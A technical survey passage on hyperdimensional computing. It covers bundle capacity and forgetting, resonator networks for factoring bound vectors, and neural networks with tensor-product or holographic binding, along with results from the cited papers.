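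| MAP, whole-number sums | Size of a sequence of sets, to relative error ε | K² log(K/(εδ)) / ε² | Cyclic shifts mark position; no item occurs more than K times |
| MAP, whole-number sums | Number of bound pairs, to relative error ε | log³(n/(εδ)) / ε² | Independent random vectors for the items; pairs may share items |
| MAP, rounded to signs | Membership in a set | n log(D/δ) | A single majority vote over the whole set |
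| MAP, rounded to signs | Membership of a role-filler pair | n log(D/δ) | Roles and fillers come from separate lists; each role occurs once |
| Counting Bloom filter | Overlap of two sets, to within ε | uv log(1/δ) / ε² | Independent sparse vectors; u and v count the items found in only one of the sets |

Computer scientists have used *Bloom filters*, which are sparse binary bundles, since 1970 to test whether an item belongs to a set. The counting version adds the vectors instead of combining them with OR. The number of dimensions it needs depends on how much two sets differ, so it suits comparisons of large sets that are nearly the same. For ordinary Bloom filters, Clarkson and colleagues prove a similar bound with an extra term that grows with the square of the overlap.

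When n₂ is 1 in the first row, the overlap test becomes a membership test. If every codebook item is a candidate, the required dimension is then proportional to n log(D/δ), the same scaling as in the earlier rule. Finding the overlap of two large sets takes many more dimensions because every item in one set creates crosstalk with every item in the other. For two sets of 50, finding the exact overlap takes about 50 times as many dimensions as testing whether one item is in such a set.

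The simple derivation treated bound pairs as independent random vectors, but pairs that share items can be dependent. Suppose a bundle contains **a** ∘ **b**, **b** ∘ **c** and **a** ∘ **c**. With sign vectors, the product of the first two equals the third because the two copies of **b** cancel. The three pairs are therefore not independent as a set, although any two of them are. Clarkson and colleagues show that compression still preserves lengths in such cases, but their bound for pairs has a higher power of the logarithm.

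A program that receives items one by one can easily violate the requirement of a single majority vote by rounding the running total to signs after each addition. After r items, each entry of the result matches the first item's entry with probability 1/2 + 1/2^r. After 11 items, the cosine between the result and the first item is about 0.001, compared with about 0.25 if the program had added all 11 before rounding. With repeated rounding, the vector would need tens of thousands of times as many entries for the first item to stand out equally well. An engineer who wants equal access to all items should therefore keep whole-number totals until the set is complete.

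### Memories that forget

Gradual forgetting is useful when items keep arriving and the list has no end. Without it, M grows without limit and eventually no item is retrievable, including the most recent. The network of Frady and colleagues can forget by multiplying its state by a number λ slightly below 1 at each step. Noise then levels off at a variance proportional to 1/(1 − λ²), while the signal of an item that arrived K steps ago shrinks by λ^K. The quantity √(N/M) in the accuracy integral becomes

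s(K) = λ^K √(N(1 − λ²))

With a codebook of 1,000, a 1 percent error requires s to be about 5.7. For N = 10,000, the choice of λ has these effects:

| λ | Items retrievable with at most 1 percent error |
|---|---|
| 0.707 | The latest 8 |
| 0.99 | About the latest 90 |
| 0.9955 | About the latest 110 |
| 0.999 | None |

The first value, 1/√2, corresponds to Kanerva's method of rescaling the total to a fixed length after every addition. It discards old items much faster than a vector of this size requires. At the other extreme, λ = 0.999 keeps so many old items that their crosstalk masks even the newest one.

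With the best decay setting, a vector holds about 110 items, compared with about 300 for one that starts empty, fills up once and doesn't decay. Handling an endless stream therefore reduces capacity by a factor of about e, or 2.7, at equal accuracy. Frady and colleagues show that when the list has a known end, decay only reduces capacity. In an endless stream, capacity still grows in proportion to N if the forgetting time does too.

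Limiting the size of the entries also makes a memory lose older items. Suppose each component is limited to values between −κ and +κ. Each new item moves it up or down by 1, so it follows a random walk between these limits. Whenever it hits a limit, it loses part of the record of earlier steps. Over a long stream, all 2κ + 1 values become equally likely, which gives a variance of κ(κ + 1)/3. Matching this to the variance under decay gives a forgetting time of about 2κ²/3 steps. Limits of ±18 therefore correspond roughly to λ = 0.9955, and the 37 possible values fit in six bits.

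The S-shaped *tanh* function, which many neural networks use to keep activity within bounds, has a similar effect. Frady and colleagues found that decay, hard limits and tanh behave very similarly when their forgetting times match. Saturating units can thus make a recurrent network favour recent items without a separate forgetting mechanism.

### What correlated items do

All of these calculations depend on crosstalk averaging out. Kleyko, Frady and Sommer (2020) warn in *Cellular Automata Can Reduce Memory Requirements of Collective-State Computing* that when the vectors contain correlations, interference becomes large and the method stops working.

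To see why, suppose the cosines between different items have an average of c and a standard deviation of σ, and vary independently from pair to pair. An absent item then has a mean match of Mc instead of 0, and its variance is Mσ². A stored item's mean is 1 + (M − 1)c. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − c, and the formulas still hold approximately if we replace N with an effective dimension:

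N_eff = (1 − c)² / σ²

For independent random vectors, c is 0 and σ² is 1/N, so the effective dimension is N. But if the items have meaningful similarities with σ = 0.1, the effective dimension is at most about 100, even if each vector has a million entries, because adding dimensions reduces accidental overlap between vectors but not their real similarities. At the 1 percent standard used above, such a vector holds about three items.

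Clusters of related items cause worse errors, because their crosstalk all has the same sign. In a bundle of ten dog breeds and *teapot*, where any two breeds have a cosine of 0.5 and *teapot* is unrelated to all of them, *teapot* has a match of 1. A breed that is *not* in the bundle has a match of 10 × 0.5 = 5, so a search for the best matches will return many absent breeds before *teapot*. Stored breeds score only slightly higher, at 5.5. They still rank above the absent breeds, but no single threshold can identify the contents of the bundle.

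Binding each item to its own random role removes most of this problem. Unbinding one role scrambles the other fillers with unrelated signs, so their similarities no longer add up. The right filler must still be distinguished from items that resemble it, which doubles the required dimension for two breeds. The roles must also be nearly orthogonal, because adding dimensions does not reduce the crosstalk between overlapping roles.

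Better decoding can also reduce crosstalk. A *Wiener filter* accounts for the correlations among all stored patterns, much as dual vectors do for tensor products, instead of comparing the vector with each item separately. Frady and colleagues found that it helps mainly when M × D is no larger than about N. With 50 positions and 1,000 items, meeting that condition would require about 50,000 dimensions.

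In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) trained a network of 1,000 units to recall sequences of random symbols, adjusting both the vectors that encoded the symbols and those that decoded them. Its accuracy rose to the level predicted for random vectors but did not exceed it, and excessive training reduced accuracy when the memory was heavily loaded. The symbols were independent and equally likely, so the network had no regularities to learn. Words in real text are not independent or equally likely, and Clarkson and colleagues leave the analysis of vectors with meaningful similarities to future work.

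## Recovering the factors of a bound vector

Unbinding recovers one member of a bound pair if the system already has the other. Decoding is much harder when every member is unknown. Suppose a vision system represents an object as

**s** = **a** ∘ **b** ∘ **c**

where **a** is a colour, **b** a shape and **c** a position, each from its own codebook. The product resembles none of its factors, so comparing **s** with the codebooks does not help. Unbinding the colour and the shape would expose the position, but finding the colour in the same way requires the shape and the position.

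With D items in each of three codebooks, there are D³ possible products, or a million when D = 100. A fourth codebook of 100 items raises this to 100 million. Kent, Frady and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization* that storing all of these products as 10,000-entry sign vectors would take about 125 gigabytes. Even with only 100 entries per vector, the 100 million products would almost certainly all be different, so the bound vector contains enough information to identify its factors, but it is difficult to find them without trying every product.

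### Searching many combinations at once

The *resonator network*, which Frady, Kent and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures*, keeps one estimate for each factor and improves them in turn. Its original version uses MAP's self-inverse binding of +1s and −1s. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the items in the first codebook, and let sgn replace each entry of a vector with its sign. The procedure has five steps:

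1. Start each estimate as a bundle of its whole codebook, so that **â** = sgn(**a**₁ + … + **a**_D), and likewise for **b̂** and **ĉ**.
2. Unbind the other two estimates from **s**, which gives **s** ∘ **b̂** ∘ **ĉ**.
3. Take the dot product of the result with every item in the first codebook. This gives D scores.
4. Multiply each item by its score, add up the results and keep only the signs. This is the new **â**.
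5. Update **b̂** and **ĉ** in the same way, always using the latest estimates, and repeat until nothing changes.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one equation:

**â** ← sgn(A Aᵀ (**s** ∘ **b̂** ∘ **ĉ**))

Aᵀ computes the scores and A forms the weighted sum. Because binding distributes over addition, **b̂** ∘ **ĉ** initially contains every pairing of a shape with a position, which is 10,000 when D = 100. Each update therefore tests all of them together, which causes heavy crosstalk.

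The starting estimates provide only a weak signal. With three codebooks of 40 items and vectors of 1,500 entries, each starting estimate has a cosine of about 0.13 with the correct item. After unbinding with two such estimates, the correct item in the remaining codebook has an average cosine of 0.13², or about 0.016, with the result. Accidental overlaps have a typical size of 0.026, so about a third of the wrong items score higher than the right one. However, the weighted sum still includes every candidate, and a small improvement in one estimate strengthens the signal for the others. Once **b̂** and **ĉ** have cosines of 0.3 with their targets, the correct item scores 0.09, which is 3.5 times the typical accidental overlap.

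This feedback explains why a typical run looks random and then ends abruptly. Frady and colleagues applied the resonator to a tree with seven leaves, each bound to its path. Looking up a leaf's position gives a product of unknown left and right turns, plus noise from the six other leaves. The resonator had five estimates, one per level, and each could be *left*, *right* or *stop*, where *stop* is a vector of all 1s. The correct answer for a leaf three levels down is therefore three turns followed by two stops, such as *right, right, left, stop, stop*. At first, each estimate's similarities to the three options changed drastically with every iteration. Then all five estimates settled at almost the same time.

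A final cleanup picks the nearest codebook item for each factor. It ignores the sign of the similarity, because reversing the signs of two factors leaves their product unchanged and the network sometimes finds such a solution.

### How large a problem it can solve

Kent and colleagues define *operational capacity* as the largest number of combinations an algorithm can search while identifying at least a given share of the factors within a given number of iterations. They set the share at 99 percent and allowed the resonator at most one iteration per thousand combinations.

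For comparison, they ran six methods that treat factorization as an optimization problem. Each represents its estimates as weighted mixtures of codebook items and adjusts the weights to bring the product of the estimates closer to **s**. Alternating least squares solves for the best weights of one factor at a time. The other five use the slope of the error to adjust the weights, each in a different way: iterative soft thresholding, a faster variant of it, projected gradient descent, multiplicative weights and map seeking circuits.

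The resonator's capacity was roughly 100 times that of any competitor with three factors, and 100 to 1,000 times with four. The test conditions favoured the competitors, since Kent and colleagues tuned the competitors' settings and gave them unlimited iterations. On the problem with three codebooks of 40 items, the resonator found every answer, while the other methods they timed found about 70 percent.

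The resonator's capacity grew with the square of the vector's dimension N. For three factors, the fitted curve is

M_max ≈ 2.0N² − 3,549N + 1.23 million

which gives about 34 million combinations at N = 5,000 and 166 million at N = 10,000. That corresponds to codebooks of about 320 and 550 items. The coefficient of N² is only 0.29 for two factors, peaks at 2.0 for three, and then declines to 0.67 for seven. Kent and colleagues have no explanation for the peak, and they obtained the quadratic law from simulations, not from a proof.

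One proposed explanation for the resonator's advantage is that it is less likely to get stuck on a wrong answer. An optimization method stops wherever no small change reduces the error, and many of these points are wrong answers. If the current estimates are a wrong combination of codebook items, projected gradient descent stays there with probability 1/M, where M is the number of combinations. For a resonator with F factors, that probability is about 1 in 2^(FN), which is negligible. The optimization methods also move gradually through mixtures of items, and in simulations a slight initial bias towards a wrong item often trapped them.

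The resonator also tolerates errors in its input. When the problem is well below capacity, it can often find the factors even after 30 percent of the signs in **s** have flipped.

### Why it may never settle

The matrix A Aᵀ also appears in the *Hopfield network*, a model of memory that feeds its state back into itself until it reaches a stored item. Its connections are symmetric, so one can define an energy that never rises, and the network must eventually settle. A resonator connects several such memories in a loop. The estimate of **b** reaches **a** through A's matrix, but the estimate of **a** reaches **b** through B's, so the connections are not symmetric and this proof of convergence fails. Kent and colleagues know of no other quantity that always falls. They tried many changes that would guarantee convergence, but each made the network worse at factoring.

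The correct answer is still a resting point, or very likely to be one, but the network may not reach it. It can enter a *limit cycle*, a sequence of states that repeats forever, or it can wander without repeating. Kent and colleagues observed three patterns in networks with 400-entry vectors and three factors:

- In small problems nearly every run converged to the right answer, and even the rare limit cycles often pointed to it.
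- In larger problems more and more runs wandered. Those that stopped by themselves were still correct.
- In very large problems the network became saturated, so that most states were resting points and the runs stopped at wrong answers.

The system can easily detect a wrong answer by multiplying the proposed factors and comparing the result with **s**. The controller in *Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners* (2026) uses this check when it factors a target point into an arm configuration. If the codebooks have not all converged after 50 iterations, or the product is not similar enough to the target, the controller replaces some of the estimates with random vectors and tries again.

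### Noise, thresholds and restarts

Randomness can also help during the search itself. Langenegger, Karunaratne and colleagues (2022), in *In-memory factorization of holographic perceptual representations*, built a factorizer from phase-change memory, which stores numbers as the electrical conductance of tiny devices. Voltages applied to a grid of these devices produce currents that add up to a matrix–vector product, so each multiplication takes the same time whatever the size of the matrix. The devices are noisy, so the same input gives slightly different scores each time, which can push the search out of a limit cycle. Du and colleagues list tolerance of errors among the reasons VSAs suit unreliable hardware.

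Langenegger and colleagues also added *sparse activations*, which set all scores below a threshold to zero before the weighted sum. They tested 5,000 products of three factors, with 256 items per codebook and vectors of only 256 entries. The plain resonator solved none of them. A digital design with the threshold but without the noise solved 95.76 percent, and the noisy hardware solved 99.71 percent. At this size, most of the improvement came from the threshold. The noise removed most of the remaining failures, and the digital design could not match the hardware's accuracy even with unlimited iterations.

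Digital chips would have to generate fresh random numbers at every step, which takes considerable resources. In *On the Role of Noise in Factorizers for Disentangling Distributed Representations*, Karunaratne, Hersche and colleagues (2024) get a similar effect by adding noise only once. They store two copies of each codebook, one to compute the scores and one to form the weighted sum, and flip random signs in the second copy. The mismatch between the copies disrupts the limit cycles. In their simulations, the plain resonator reached its limit at about 10⁵, 10⁶ and 10⁷ combinations for two, three and four factors. Both kinds of noise raised the limit at least fiftyfold. With four factors, the one-time version reached its limit above 5 × 10⁹ combinations, while noise at every step still worked at the largest sizes tested, up to 10¹¹.

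In *Factorizers for Distributed Sparse Block Codes*, Hersche, Terzić and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to sparse block codes, which have a single 1 in each block, but let the estimates spread their weight within a block. Their factorizer uses randomness only when the search has stalled. If no score for a factor passes the threshold, it restarts that factor from a bundle of randomly chosen items. With codebooks of 1,000 items and vectors of 512 entries, the search took about 16 iterations on average with bundles of 100 and 39 with bundles of 10. Restarting from all 1,000 items reduced accuracy to 46.9 percent because of crosstalk.

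The number of iterations understates the work, because each one compares an estimate with every item in every codebook:

| Factorizer | Entries per vector | Combinations | Correct | Average iterations | Comparisons with codebook items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain resonator | 256 | 256³ = 16.8 million | None | – | – |
| Threshold, no noise | 256 | 16.8 million | 95.76% | 3,802 | 2.9 million |
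| Threshold and memory noise | 256 | 16.8 million | 99.71% | 3,312 | 2.5 million |
| Block codes with restarts | 512 | 1,000² = 1 million | 99.4% | 15.7 | 31,000 |

The memory-based factorizer makes about one comparison for every seven possible combinations, a modest advantage over exhaustive search by this count. Its speed and low energy use depend largely on the hardware, which makes 256 comparisons in one step. Langenegger and colleagues estimate that a purpose-built chip would use 33 microjoules per query, about a twelfth of what their digital design needs. The block code factorizer makes about one comparison for every thirty combinations, although it uses longer vectors and solves a smaller problem.

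Capacities from different papers are hard to compare because the papers define capacity differently. Karunaratne and colleagues require 99 percent accuracy, as Kent and colleagues do, but they let the search run for far more iterations, almost as many as there are combinations. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026), which tests a resonator on optically generated vectors, defines capacity as the size at which half of the trials succeed, with up to six attempts of 80 iterations each.

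### Diffusion in place of the resonator

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, usually with a trained neural network. *Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition* (Yeung, Zakeri and colleagues, 2026) runs one diffusion process per factor and adds a term that pulls the product of the estimates towards **s**. The method needs no training, because the possible values of each factor are the items in its codebook and the ideal denoising step has an exact formula.

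With 1,000-entry vectors and 100 iterations, the best versions of the diffusion method could search about twice as many combinations as a resonator at 95 percent accuracy. With five factors, one version could search 5.38 times as many. The method also works better on bundles of several products. Yeung and colleagues tested this on a problem with three factors and 10,000 combinations, using random noise to simulate the other products. With noise equivalent to three other products, the resonator identified 79.5 percent of the factors and the best diffusion version identified 88.5 percent. With noise equivalent to seven, the figures were 25.6 and 51.0 percent.

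Yeung and colleagues call the resonator the state of the art, but their comparison leaves out factorizers that use noise or restarts. These had already improved on the plain resonator by much more than a factor of two, though often with thousands of iterations. It is therefore an open question which approach is better given the same amount of computation.

### From images to integers

Frady and colleagues used the resonator to describe images of one to three coloured handwritten digits. Ten digits, seven colours and nine positions make 630 possible objects and about 250 million possible scenes. They trained an ordinary neural network on 100,000 images to output, for each scene, a 500-entry vector that is the sum of one bound product per object. A resonator given this vector converges on one of the objects. The system then subtracts that object's product, resets the estimates and repeats the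 process to find the next one.

With exact scene vectors, the resonator made no mistakes. The neural network's output contained errors, which increased with the number of digits, and the resonator could correct many of them but not the largest. Karunaratne and colleagues point out that subtracting objects one at a time also amplifies the noise in what remains. Langenegger and colleagues tested their hardware on images from a visual reasoning test, each reduced to a single product. It identified the attributes correctly in 99.42 percent of 1,000 cases.

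Factorization can also shrink an image classifier. The last layer of a standard classifier stores a separate vector for each class. Hersche and colleagues instead gave each of 1,000 classes an arbitrary pair of items from two codebooks of 32, trained the network to output the bound pair, and used the factorizer to identify the pair. Across several networks and datasets, this removed 0.5 to 44.5 percent of all parameters, and accuracy fell by at most 4.46 percent.

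The vector for an integer can also be a product of other vectors. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025), which adds arithmetic to a version of Lisp built on hypervectors, represents an integer by its remainders after division by several fixed numbers. For example, 17 leaves remainders of 2, 2 and 3 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. Binding one vector for each remainder gives the vector for the integer, and a resonator recovers the remainders when a person needs to read the result. With these divisors, three codebooks containing 15 vectors in total can distinguish 105 integers.

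Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2022), in *Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations*, go further and turn the search for prime factors into a search for vector factors. They start with one vector of random phases, **z**, and represent a number x by multiplying every phase by log x and a large constant. Binding adds phases, and log x + log y = log xy, so

**z**(log x) ∘ **z**(log y) = **z**(log xy)

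The vector for a number is thus the product of the vectors for its prime factors. The large constant keeps the vectors for neighbouring primes dissimilar. To factor 603,329, Kleyko and colleagues gave the resonator a codebook of all 26,135 primes up to half that number. Its estimates fluctuated chaotically for about 30 iterations and then settled on 757 and 797.

This demonstration is not a practical way to factor integers. Dividing 603,329 by each prime in turn finds 757 on the 134th attempt. Kleyko and colleagues also found that the required dimension grows in proportion to the number of candidate primes, which grows exponentially with the number of digits. Other learned or brain-inspired methods have a similar scaling problem. In *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*, O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters.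 With the help of a classical algorithm, it factored one of 15,523 test numbers of up to 68 bits. The computing power needed for a fixed accuracy rose exponentially with the number of bits. By comparison, 603,329 has 20 bits, and the largest number of this type that conventional algorithms have publicly factored has 896.

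## Neural networks with binding built in

In most of the systems described so far, a designer chooses the roles and draws the item vectors at random. But binding and bundling consist of multiplications and additions, so a neural network can include them as fixed steps and learn the vectors. It does this by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error. Since about 2015, researchers have built such networks with tensor products and with holographic binding. Several do far better than standard networks on tests that recombine familiar parts in new ways, but their gains on ordinary tasks are mostly small.

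### A memory made of triples

Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, trained a network to answer questions about short stories. The network turns each sentence into vectors for two entities and a relation, and adds their three-way product to a three-dimensional array, **F**. "Mary went to the kitchen" might become **mary** ⊗ **is-at** ⊗ **kitchen**. To answer "Where is Mary?", the network unbinds **mary** and **is-at** from **F**. Small subnetworks, trained together with the rest of the system, produce all these vectors.

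When Mary moves, her old location has to go. The basic update is therefore

**F** ← **F** + **e**₁ ⊗ **r** ⊗ (**e**₂ − **w**)

where **e**₁ and **e**₂ are the entities, **r** is the relation, and **w** is whatever **F** currently returns for **e**₁ and **r**. Two more updates of the same form keep the old target under a different relation and store the reverse link, so that "John is left of Mary" also records that Mary is right of John.

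The standard recurrent network of the time, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has no such operation for looking up an entity. On bAbI, a set of 20 types of question about synthetic stories, the best LSTM runs had an average error of 36.4 percent. Schlag and Schmidhuber's network averaged 1.34 percent when it learned all 20 types together, compared with 6.4 percent for the best earlier network with an external memory. This comparison slightly favours Schlag and Schmidhuber's network because it receives whole sentences, while networks of the earlier type read word by word.

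Schlag and Schmidhuber also tested recombination directly. They added five new names to eight of the question types, but some names appeared in training with only one or two of the eight. The network still answered accurately when a name appeared in a question type it had never been paired with in training. The network's learned vectors help to explain this. In one task, the vectors for the first entity fell into four clusters, one for each entity, which were nearly orthogonal, much as random hypervectors would be. Places were separated less cleanly, with *kitchen* sharing a cluster with *bathroom*, and *garden* with *hallway*.

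Training takes a lot of memory because gradient descent needs the intermediate values from every step of the story, and a cube has far more of them than an LSTM's vector. Training was also unstable at the start, so Schlag and Schmidhuber sometimes had to restart it.

### Attention with roles

A transformer layer runs several attention operations, called *heads*, side by side. Head h retrieves a weighted sum of value vectors, **v**_h, and the layer adds up the results after multiplying each by a learned matrix W_h. The TP-Transformer of Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, inserts one multiplication:

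Standard attention: Σ_h W_h **v**_h

TP-Transformer: Σ_h W_h(**v**_h ∘ **r**_h)

The role vector **r**_h is a learned linear function of the vector at the reading position, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. (Both versions also add a constant vector.) This is MAP's binding applied to learned real-valued vectors. Schlag and colleagues would have preferred the full tensor product, but it needed too much computation unless they shrank the vectors until they were too small for the task. They argue that the loss is limited because training can adjust the linear maps that produce **v**_h and **r**_h so that the most important products fall on the diagonal of the tensor product.

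Schlag and colleagues added roles to address a version of the red-square problem. In (a/b)/(c/d), suppose the position of *a* collects information from *b*, and the position of *c* collects it from *d*. If a later layer averages the two positions, it gets the same result as for (a/d)/(c/b). Multiplying *b* by a role vector computed at *a*, and *d* by one computed at *c*, makes the results different. They concede that a standard transformer can also distinguish the two expressions with other heads or with the feed-forward networks between attention layers.

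They tested the design on the Mathematics Dataset, whose problems are written as strings of characters and fall into 56 categories, from arithmetic to calculus. "Interpolation" problems resemble the training problems, while "extrapolation" problems go beyond them, for example in size.

| Model | Weights | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, earlier published result | 30 million | 76.0% | 50.0% |
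| Transformer, retrained | 44.2 million | 79.5% | 53.3% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.9% | 54.7% |
| TP-Transformer, slightly smaller than the retrained baseline | 43.0 million | 80.5% | 52.0% |
| TP-Transformer, smallest version | 30.0 million | 79.0% | 54.7% |

The full model set a record, but a standard transformer, made larger and trained for longer, achieved about 60 percent of the same improvement over the earlier interpolation result. At nearly equal size, binding raised accuracy by one point on interpolation and lowered it by more than one on extrapolation. The smallest version is better evidence for the design, since it roughly matched the standard transformer with a third fewer weights. The benefit also varied by topic. On mixed arithmetic, *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) reports accuracies of about 83 percent for the TP-Transformer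 and 61 percent for a standard transformer.

The learned roles made sense to a human reader. When Schlag and colleagues grouped one head's role vectors into 20 clusters, digits in numerators fell into different clusters from digits in denominators. A number in the denominator of a denominator was grouped with the numerators, which is correct because dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its inverse.

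### The choice of roles

The same design did badly on language. Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021), in *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, trained six-layer models from scratch to summarize news stories, how-to guides and scientific papers. The 2019 version, whose role vectors can take any value, came last on all four datasets, behind the standard transformer. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a version in which each head picks from a learned dictionary of 50 roles. If **f** is the output of attention, the layer passes on

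**r** ∘ **f** + **f**

instead of **f** alone. Nothing forced a head to choose a single role, but more than 90 percent of the choices put a weight above 0.98 on one dictionary entry.

ROUGE-2, a standard measure, scores a summary by the word pairs it shares with a human-written one. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, the dictionary version scored 14.1, the standard transformer 13.0 and the 2019 design 11.3. On CNN and *Daily Mail* stories, where summaries copy more of the source, the standard transformer scored slightly higher than the dictionary version, 18.7 to 18.4. Human judges also compared 120 pairs of summaries of BBC articles and 120 of how-to guides. Overall, they preferred the dictionary version to the standard transformer by 52 to 48 for the BBC articles and 59 to 43 for the guides, and the rest were ties. On both datasets, however, they thought the standard transformer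 was better at choosing the important content.

Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers to read grammatical and other information from the vectors. Using role vectors from the last layer, the classifiers scored 56.0 out of 100 at predicting the next word's part of speech, but only 42.2 at predicting the type of a named entity, such as person or place. The role vectors therefore carried more information about grammar than about meaning, although the network was trained without labels for either.

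Finding suitable roles is harder when the input combines things in a new way. Park, Choi and Lee (2024), in *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation*, blame the simple subnetworks that earlier designs use to extract roles and fillers. Their replacement makes the roles and fillers compete for parts of the input. If **k**_i is a key vector for input part i and **q**_j is a query vector for component j, which may be a role or a filler, then part i goes to component j with weight

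a_ij = exp(**k**_i · **q**_j) / Σ_l exp(**k**_i · **q**_l)

Here the attention weights add up to 1 over the components, not over the inputs as in ordinary attention. An input that goes mostly to one component is therefore largely unavailable to the others. The network can repeat this step to sharpen the division.

The change cut the error of Schlag and Schmidhuber's network from 8.7 to 5.6 percent on a version of bAbI whose test stories contain unfamiliar names. Park and colleagues also added it to the Linear Transformer, a variant whose attention stores keys and values as a sum of outer products. The Linear Transformer's accuracy on questions about a single object in an image rose from 69.3 to 98.9 percent, but its accuracy on questions about two objects rose only from 75.5 to 78.6 percent. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the change reduced *perplexity*, a measure of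 how poorly a model predicts the next word, only slightly, from 37.5 to 37.2.

### Programs that operate on trees

The designs above bind vectors but leave most of the later processing to ordinary layers. Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, fixed the processing as well. Their Differentiable Tree Machine stores whole trees as tensor products and changes them only with Smolensky's linear maps for *car*, *cdr* and *cons*, which extract the left branch, extract the right branch and join two trees. Each step produces

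**O** = w₁ car(**T**₁) + w₂ cdr(**T**₂) + w₃ (cons(**T**₃, **T**₄) + **s** ⊗ **r**_root)

A small transformer chooses the weights w, which add up to 1; the trees **T**, each a weighted mixture of the trees in memory; and the symbol **s** to place at the top of a new tree. Early in training the machine blends several operations and trees. By the end it nearly always picks one of each, so a person can read its steps as a program.

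One task is to convert sentence trees to logical form and back. After 10,000 training examples, a standard transformer, an LSTM and two networks designed for trees all handled familiar cases almost perfectly. All four scored 0 percent on unseen adjectives, and the best reached 10 percent on longer strings of adjectives in new positions. The tree machine scored 100 percent on both. When Soulos and colleagues had the machine learn the tree operations instead of building them in, accuracy stayed at 99 percent for new words but fell to 35 percent for new structures. Separating words from positions was therefore enough for new words, but new structures required the built-in operations. Blending was also essential, since versions that had to make all-or-nothing choices during training learned almost nothing.

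The machine also learned to insert new words, although none of its three built-in operations seems to allow this. Turning logical form into a passive sentence requires adding the words *was* and *by*. To add a word, the machine takes the right branch of a tree that has only a left branch, which gives an empty tree, and then joins two empty trees under the new word.

Because the 2023 version reserves space for every possible position, it could not fit even one example of a program-translation task into memory. Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, store only the occupied positions, each labelled with a binary number that encodes its path. Extracting a branch then means selecting the odd or even numbers and deleting their last bit. Together with a more economical way of summarizing trees for the transformer,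 this cut the model from 72 million weights to 1 million and made it about 13 times as fast. It can also read plain sequences. The results below are the best of five runs, for models trained from scratch:

| Test | Standard transformer | Sparse tree machine |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic commands, unseen word | 0% | 99% |
| Synthetic commands, longer sequences | 7% | 75% |
| Synthetic commands, very different word combinations | 2% | 3% |
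| Program translation, unseen variable name | 3% | 61% |
| Geography questions to database queries, familiar kinds | 88% | 73% |
| Geography questions to database queries, new templates | 79% | 20% |

The tree machine's advantage disappears on the geography questions, the only test in the table with natural English. Soulos and colleagues caution against reading much into small differences on this dataset because it has only about 500 training examples, but the gap here is large, at 79 against 20 percent. The score for longer sequences also depended on a hand-written parser that turned the target outputs into trees for training. With a generic tree that carried no information about structure, the score fell from 75 to 6 percent.

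### Holographic binding with learned vectors

Circular convolution and its relatives avoid the growth of tensor products, and their first success in a trained model used them for scoring facts. A *knowledge graph* is a database of triples such as (Obama, born in, Hawaii). Nickel, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *Holographic Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs*, estimate the probability that a triple is true as

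σ(**r** · (**s** ⋆ **o**)), with (**s** ⋆ **o**)_k = Σ_i s_i o_(k+i)

Here **s**, **o** and **r** are learned vectors for the subject, object and relation, the index k + i wraps around, and σ maps the score to between 0 and 1. The operation ⋆ is circular correlation, which Plate used for unbinding. Unlike convolution, it gives a different result when the subject and object are swapped, which is necessary for relations like "born in".

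RESCAL, an earlier method, used the full tensor product **s** ⊗ **o**, so every relation needed d² weights for entity vectors with d entries, while correlation needs only d. On one standard benchmark this meant 3.3 million weights instead of 32.5 million, and Nickel and colleagues' method outperformed earlier ones at predicting missing links. Crosstalk matters less here than in a conventional holographic memory, because the model only computes a score and never has to retrieve an item from a crowded vector. Training can also adjust the vectors to correct the scores. Hayashi and Shimbo (2017), in *On the Equivalence of Holographic and Complex Embeddings for Link Prediction*, proved that the method gives the same scores, up to scaling, as a rival method that multiplies complex numbers entry by entry, so its success does not depend on convolution as such.

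Danihelka, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Associative Long Short-Term Memory*, did build a memory that retrieves items. A normal LSTM updates its memory **c** by fading the old contents and adding a new input **u**. The associative version first binds **u** to a key **k**, and keeps several copies of the memory, each with its own fixed permutation P_s of the key:

**c**_s ← g **c**_s + P_s(**k**) ∘ **u**

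The vectors are complex, ∘ multiplies matching entries, and g controls the fading of each entry separately. To read an item, the network unbinds it from every copy and averages the results. The right item is the same in each copy but the crosstalk differs, so the variance of the noise is proportional to the number of items divided by the number of copies. Extra copies therefore play the same role as extra dimensions in the usual capacity law.

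An Associative LSTM with 128 units has about 65,500 weights however many copies of its memory it keeps, whereas enlarging a standard LSTM from 128 to 512 units raises its weights from 73,000 to 1.08 million. With four copies, the Associative LSTM learned to predict closing tags in XML, a nested markup language, from fewer training examples than the 512-unit LSTM needed. It ran slightly slower, at 16 percent of the speed of the 128-unit LSTM, compared with 18 percent for the 512-unit LSTM.

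When the vectors are learned, training can shrink some Fourier coefficients towards zero, which makes exact unbinding very noisy. Ganesan and colleagues solved this in *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021) by projecting each vector **b** onto the nearest unitary one:

b̂_f ← b̂_f / |b̂_f|

Plate's simple unbinding is then exact. Ganesan and colleagues reported that the projection made retrieval more than 100 times as effective. They also used it in classifiers that output one fixed-size vector of bundled labels instead of a separate number for each possible label.

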